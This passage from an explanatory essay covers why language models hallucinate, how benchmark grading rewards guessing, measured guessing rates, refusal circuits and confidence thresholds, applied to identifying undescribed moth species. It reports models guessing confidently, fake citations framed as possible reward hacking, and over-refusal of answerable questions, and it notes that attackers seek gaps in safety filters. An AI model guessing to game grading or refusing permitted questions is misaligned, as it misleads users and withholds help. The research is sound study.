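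The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces statements it rates above 1/E with how often those statements occur in the training text. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person. But if the training text always gives a date, this model's δ would be 20%, which cancels the bound. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the text better. They cite tests in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

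The bound therefore applies to a base model, before any further training, and does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. The paper gives the example of a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which could reply "I don't know" to any question they can't answer and never hallucinate.

The bound also assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the others. This holds well for birthdays but less well for moths, because a model can often infer a moth's genus from its resemblance to other moths. Another assumption is that users ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text. The team concedes that this is unrealistic and expects more errors where it fails. Counting single mentions is informative about named species that appear rarely or never in the training text, but it can't reveal how many undescribed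 species there are, because no training text mentions those by scientific name.

*Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the bound and separates two claims: that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and that it does so at a particular rate. The earlier bound weakens as the training text grows, and eventually guarantees nothing, unless we add an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen facts. The 2025 bound gets tighter with more text, but only because it assumes the right answers are random.

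### What grading rewards

After pretraining, developers could train a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always the better strategy, even for a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way, and the tenth gave "I don't know" at most partial credit.

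OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Accuracy alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this, because a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh hundreds of others that reward guessing.

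A model may give a false answer because it lacks the fact or because training rewarded guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the analysis by Kalai and colleagues does not separate these causes empirically. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve little in either case, but the honest response differs.

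### How often current assistants guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. The hallucination rate is the share of questions on which the model guessed instead of declining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

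A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The test's overall score appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Opus 5.5 scored 48, which implies that it got about 65% of the questions right, got 17% wrong and declined the other 17%. The next table applies different penalties to the same results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
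|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 58 | 53 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Opus 5.5 is best if errors carry no penalty, Carbon at penalties of 1 and 3, and Argon at 9. This assumes that each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, but a model told that the penalty is 9 might decline more often.

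How often models guess can change much faster than how much they know. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The small gain in knowledge cannot explain most of that drop, so training must matter a great deal, although the figures do not show which change in training caused it. The rate later rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a newer model can also guess more.

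Grading has begun to change too. In the October version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives factual accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If the second part is one minus the hallucination rate, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and declines the rest would raise its expected score with one more guess only if that guess were at least 56% likely to be right. That is a substantial deterrent to guessing, but these two parts make up only 15% of the index.

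Somebody knows the answer to each of these questions. A model that declines most unfamiliar questions about history might still name an undescribed moth, because the photograph looks familiar.

### How familiarity suppresses "I don't know"

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that language models use to decline questions. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. Some patterns were active when the model processed the name of an athlete or film it could recall facts about, and others when it processed a name it could not. Artificially strengthening these patterns could make a chat model refuse questions about well-known people or invent answers about unknown ones. The patterns came from the base model, which suggests that chat training reused an existing recognition mechanism.

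Anthropic's researchers found a similar arrangement in Claude. A circuit that makes the model decline to answer is active by default, and features that respond to known entities switch it off. The researchers suspect that many hallucinations occur when these features do so by mistake. For example, a name may be familiar enough to switch off the circuit even though the model has learned almost nothing about the person. Similarly, an undescribed moth can activate the features of a listed one.

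Novelty may be harder to detect in a photograph than in a name. An unfamiliar name in a question is a clue that the model lacks the answer. When a user uploads a picture and types "What species is this?", the text contains no such clue, so any sign of novelty has to come from the image. The experiments with athletes and films do not test whether a model can detect novelty that way.

A model may also answer despite carrying a signal that it should decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models just before the first word of a response. They subtracted the highest logit of any word that would begin an admission of ignorance from the highest logit of any other word. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. In one example, the question had no answer, but the difference was 3.25, which made the leading answer word about 26 times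 as probable as the leading word for declining.

This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 81%, so the models held relevant information. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with individual models ranging from 11% to 41%. The team traced the decision to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and later ones reduced it, but often not enough to reverse it. Strengthening the later components barely helped, even when the team multiplied their output by 1,000.

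The models in this study were small, and many of the questions were unanswerable for reasons visible in the text, such as a missing document. An undescribed moth has no visible feature that marks it as undescribed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Their internal activity indicated whether a problem was solvable, but they often failed to say that it was not.

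Large models have this problem too. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading language models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields that this training targets. Those models are now more than a year old, and the recent spread in hallucination rates from 4% to 59% shows that developers can change this behaviour. But a low rate on obscure facts does not guarantee that a model will notice a false premise, let alone a new species.

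Very recent categories add another difficulty. ChatGPT gave the Colombian porcupine an outdated name, and nothing in the photograph could have shown that taxonomists had changed the classification.

### When declining is the better choice

An assistant that can estimate its chance of being right still needs a rule for when to answer. C. K. Chow worked one out in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an abstention costs 1 and an error costs c. If the answer is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p) × c on average. Answering is therefore better than abstaining only when

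p > 1 − 1/c.

If an error is four times as bad as an abstention, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. This matches the 3-point penalty in the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, where a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero, so declining is one point worse than a right answer and a mistake is four points worse.

The difficulty with new classes is that a classifier's confidence is not p. In the earlier example with three moths, softmax gave the first moth 93.6%, but only on the condition that the photograph showed one of the three. If there is a 30% chance that it shows something else, the probability that the name is right is

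0.70 × 0.936 = 65.5%.

The expected penalty for answering is 0.345 × 4, or 1.38, so the assistant should abstain. If the developers had compared the raw confidence of 93.6% with the threshold, the assistant would have named the moth. With these penalties, it should give a name only if the chance of an unlisted species is below about 20%.

The same reasoning applies to partial answers. Suppose the assistant is 92% sure of the genus, and a correct genus name carries a loss of 0.4 because it is less useful than a species name. The expected loss of naming the genus is then 0.92 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 4, or about 0.69, which is lower than that of either abstaining or naming the species.

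Chow's rule is simple, but the 30% is hard to estimate. An expert can check a sample to estimate the average rate, but the chance for a particular photograph may be much higher or lower. The harm from a wrong answer and the expense of checking it also depend on the user. Kalai and colleagues call it impractical for general benchmarks to match their penalties to real harms, because those harms differ between applications. The team running a single field project can match them more closely, because it knows roughly how much harm a wrong record does and what an hour of a taxonomist's time costs.

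### What the assistant should say

The best-supported design choice is to have the assistant answer at a coarser level. In the bird test by Lawrence and colleagues, GPT-5 named the right species for 10.4% of the identifiable birds and the right genus for 45.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 12.7% and 52.8%. The genus was right about four times as often as the species but still wrong about half the time, so the assistant may need to name only the family or order.

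How developers implement this matters. For CLIP-type models, adding genus names to the list of species worked far worse than adding up the probabilities of the species in each genus.

The assistant should also describe the animal's visible features separately from its proposed name. A description such as "straw-coloured, with two faint stripes on each forewing" remains useful even if the name is wrong, and a taxonomist can compare it with other specimens years later. Describing the animal before naming it may also make the description more accurate. A model that has already chosen a name could list the typical features of that species instead of those in the picture, which may be why one model in the TerraIncognita test cited a coiled tongue that was not visible. This improvement is plausible, but these studies did not test it, and a user should still check the description against the photograph.

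When a picture is not enough, the assistant can ask for more evidence. For the unidentifiable birds, that would be a sharper picture, another angle or a recording of the song. Models often gave the wrong reason for abstaining, so developers could give the assistant a list of useful evidence for each group of species. If the user provides everything on the list and no known species fits, that is better evidence of a new species than one ambiguous photograph.

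### Checking names and counting the unknowns

Kyoseva reports that the Colombian study recommends checking each suggested name against current classifications and known ranges. Checking a current classification could have shown that the porcupine's name was outdated. The fieldwork also found an armadillo, *Cabassous centralis*, that has had a name for decades but has few verified public photographs, so being listed in a catalogue does little to help a model recognise it.

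Checking a catalogue can rule out a name more easily than it can confirm one, because an undescribed moth may well live in the same forest as its closest relative. Access to search also does not remove the incentive to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues note, the usual grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to settle the question.

The study also recommends sending uncertain or high-stakes cases to specialists. Its author, Gustavo Paez Salamanca, warns that a wrong name could enter biodiversity records and distort what researchers believe about a species' distribution. If an assistant mistakes a rare animal for a common one, the rare animal may go unnoticed.

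A project should send experts a random sample of the photographs that the assistant named confidently, as well as the uncertain ones. In one test described earlier, more than a third of the photographs of unknown birds received a confidence of at least 90%, so a review of only the uncertain cases would have missed them.

If an expert also checks a random sample of all the photographs, developers can estimate how common unlisted species are. They can use this estimate as the chance of novelty in Chow's rule and repeat the check when the season, site or camera changes. If the estimate rises, the list of species or the model may need updating.

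### Request routers and safety filters

Many assistants contain classifiers that users never see. A router sends each request to one of several models or tools, and a safety filter decides whether a request or response falls into a prohibited category. Both work from a list of categories that somebody wrote, but people keep inventing new kinds of requests and misuse.

A router that uses softmax assigns every request to one of its existing categories. If those are coding, medicine and travel, a question about repairing a harpsichord goes to whichever scores highest, possibly with high confidence. The mistake does little harm if all the destinations are general models, but it is more serious if one of them is a narrow tool that can't detect requests outside its field. A general-purpose destination for requests that fit no category would limit the damage.

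Safety filters have a more dangerous default, because a failure to detect harm in effect counts as evidence of safety. Suppose a filter scores a request separately for weapons, fraud and self-harm, and allows it if all three scores are low. A new kind of harm that matches none of the categories will pass. Adding a "harmless" category does not help, because "harmless" then becomes the label for anything the developers did not anticipate.

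It makes more sense to handle unfamiliar requests cautiously, for example by limiting which tools the assistant can use, than to block them all, because most of the blocked requests could be harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 involves a new kind of misuse, and a novelty detector catches half of those with a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, it would flag 50 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 200 would be right. People should review a sample of the flagged requests and a sample of those the filter allowed, since a missing category would show up among the allowed ones.

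Past samples are a weaker guide for misuse than for moths, because moths do not adapt to a classifier, while people who want to evade a filter look for whatever its categories leave out. The share of misuse made up of new kinds could therefore rise soon after a review finds almost none.

### The cost of declining too often

An assistant that always declines never gives a wrong name, but it is useless. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. A model can get a low rate by declining whatever it does not know, even if it knows very little, so developers should also look at accuracy when they choose a model.

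Of the two Gemini models, Carbon gave right answers to about 10% more of the questions than Argon did, and wrong answers to about 2.5% more. That is a net benefit unless a wrong answer does at least about four times as much harm as a right one does good. Part of the difference probably comes from Carbon knowing more, so making Argon less cautious might not bring the same benefit.

Telling a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could answer. In a test of 50 questions, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that such instructions eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both models declined 10% of the answerable questions. The test is small and the models are old, so that percentage is weak evidence about current assistants.

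Needless refusals also hinder species discovery. If an assistant answers "Unknown" for every worn or blurred moth, experts will spend most of their time on common species and may start ignoring the label. Lowering the confidence threshold for naming a species would leave experts fewer moths to review, but the assistant would misidentify more new species as known ones.

A better signal can reduce both kinds of error. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small additional network on the components they had identified and used it to decide whether a model should answer. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did on its own, and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The gains also held in larger models and on question sets the network had not been trained on. For undescribed species, the equivalent would be a signal that distinguishes a new moth species from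 a worn specimen of a known one. For cryptic species, that signal would have to come from DNA.
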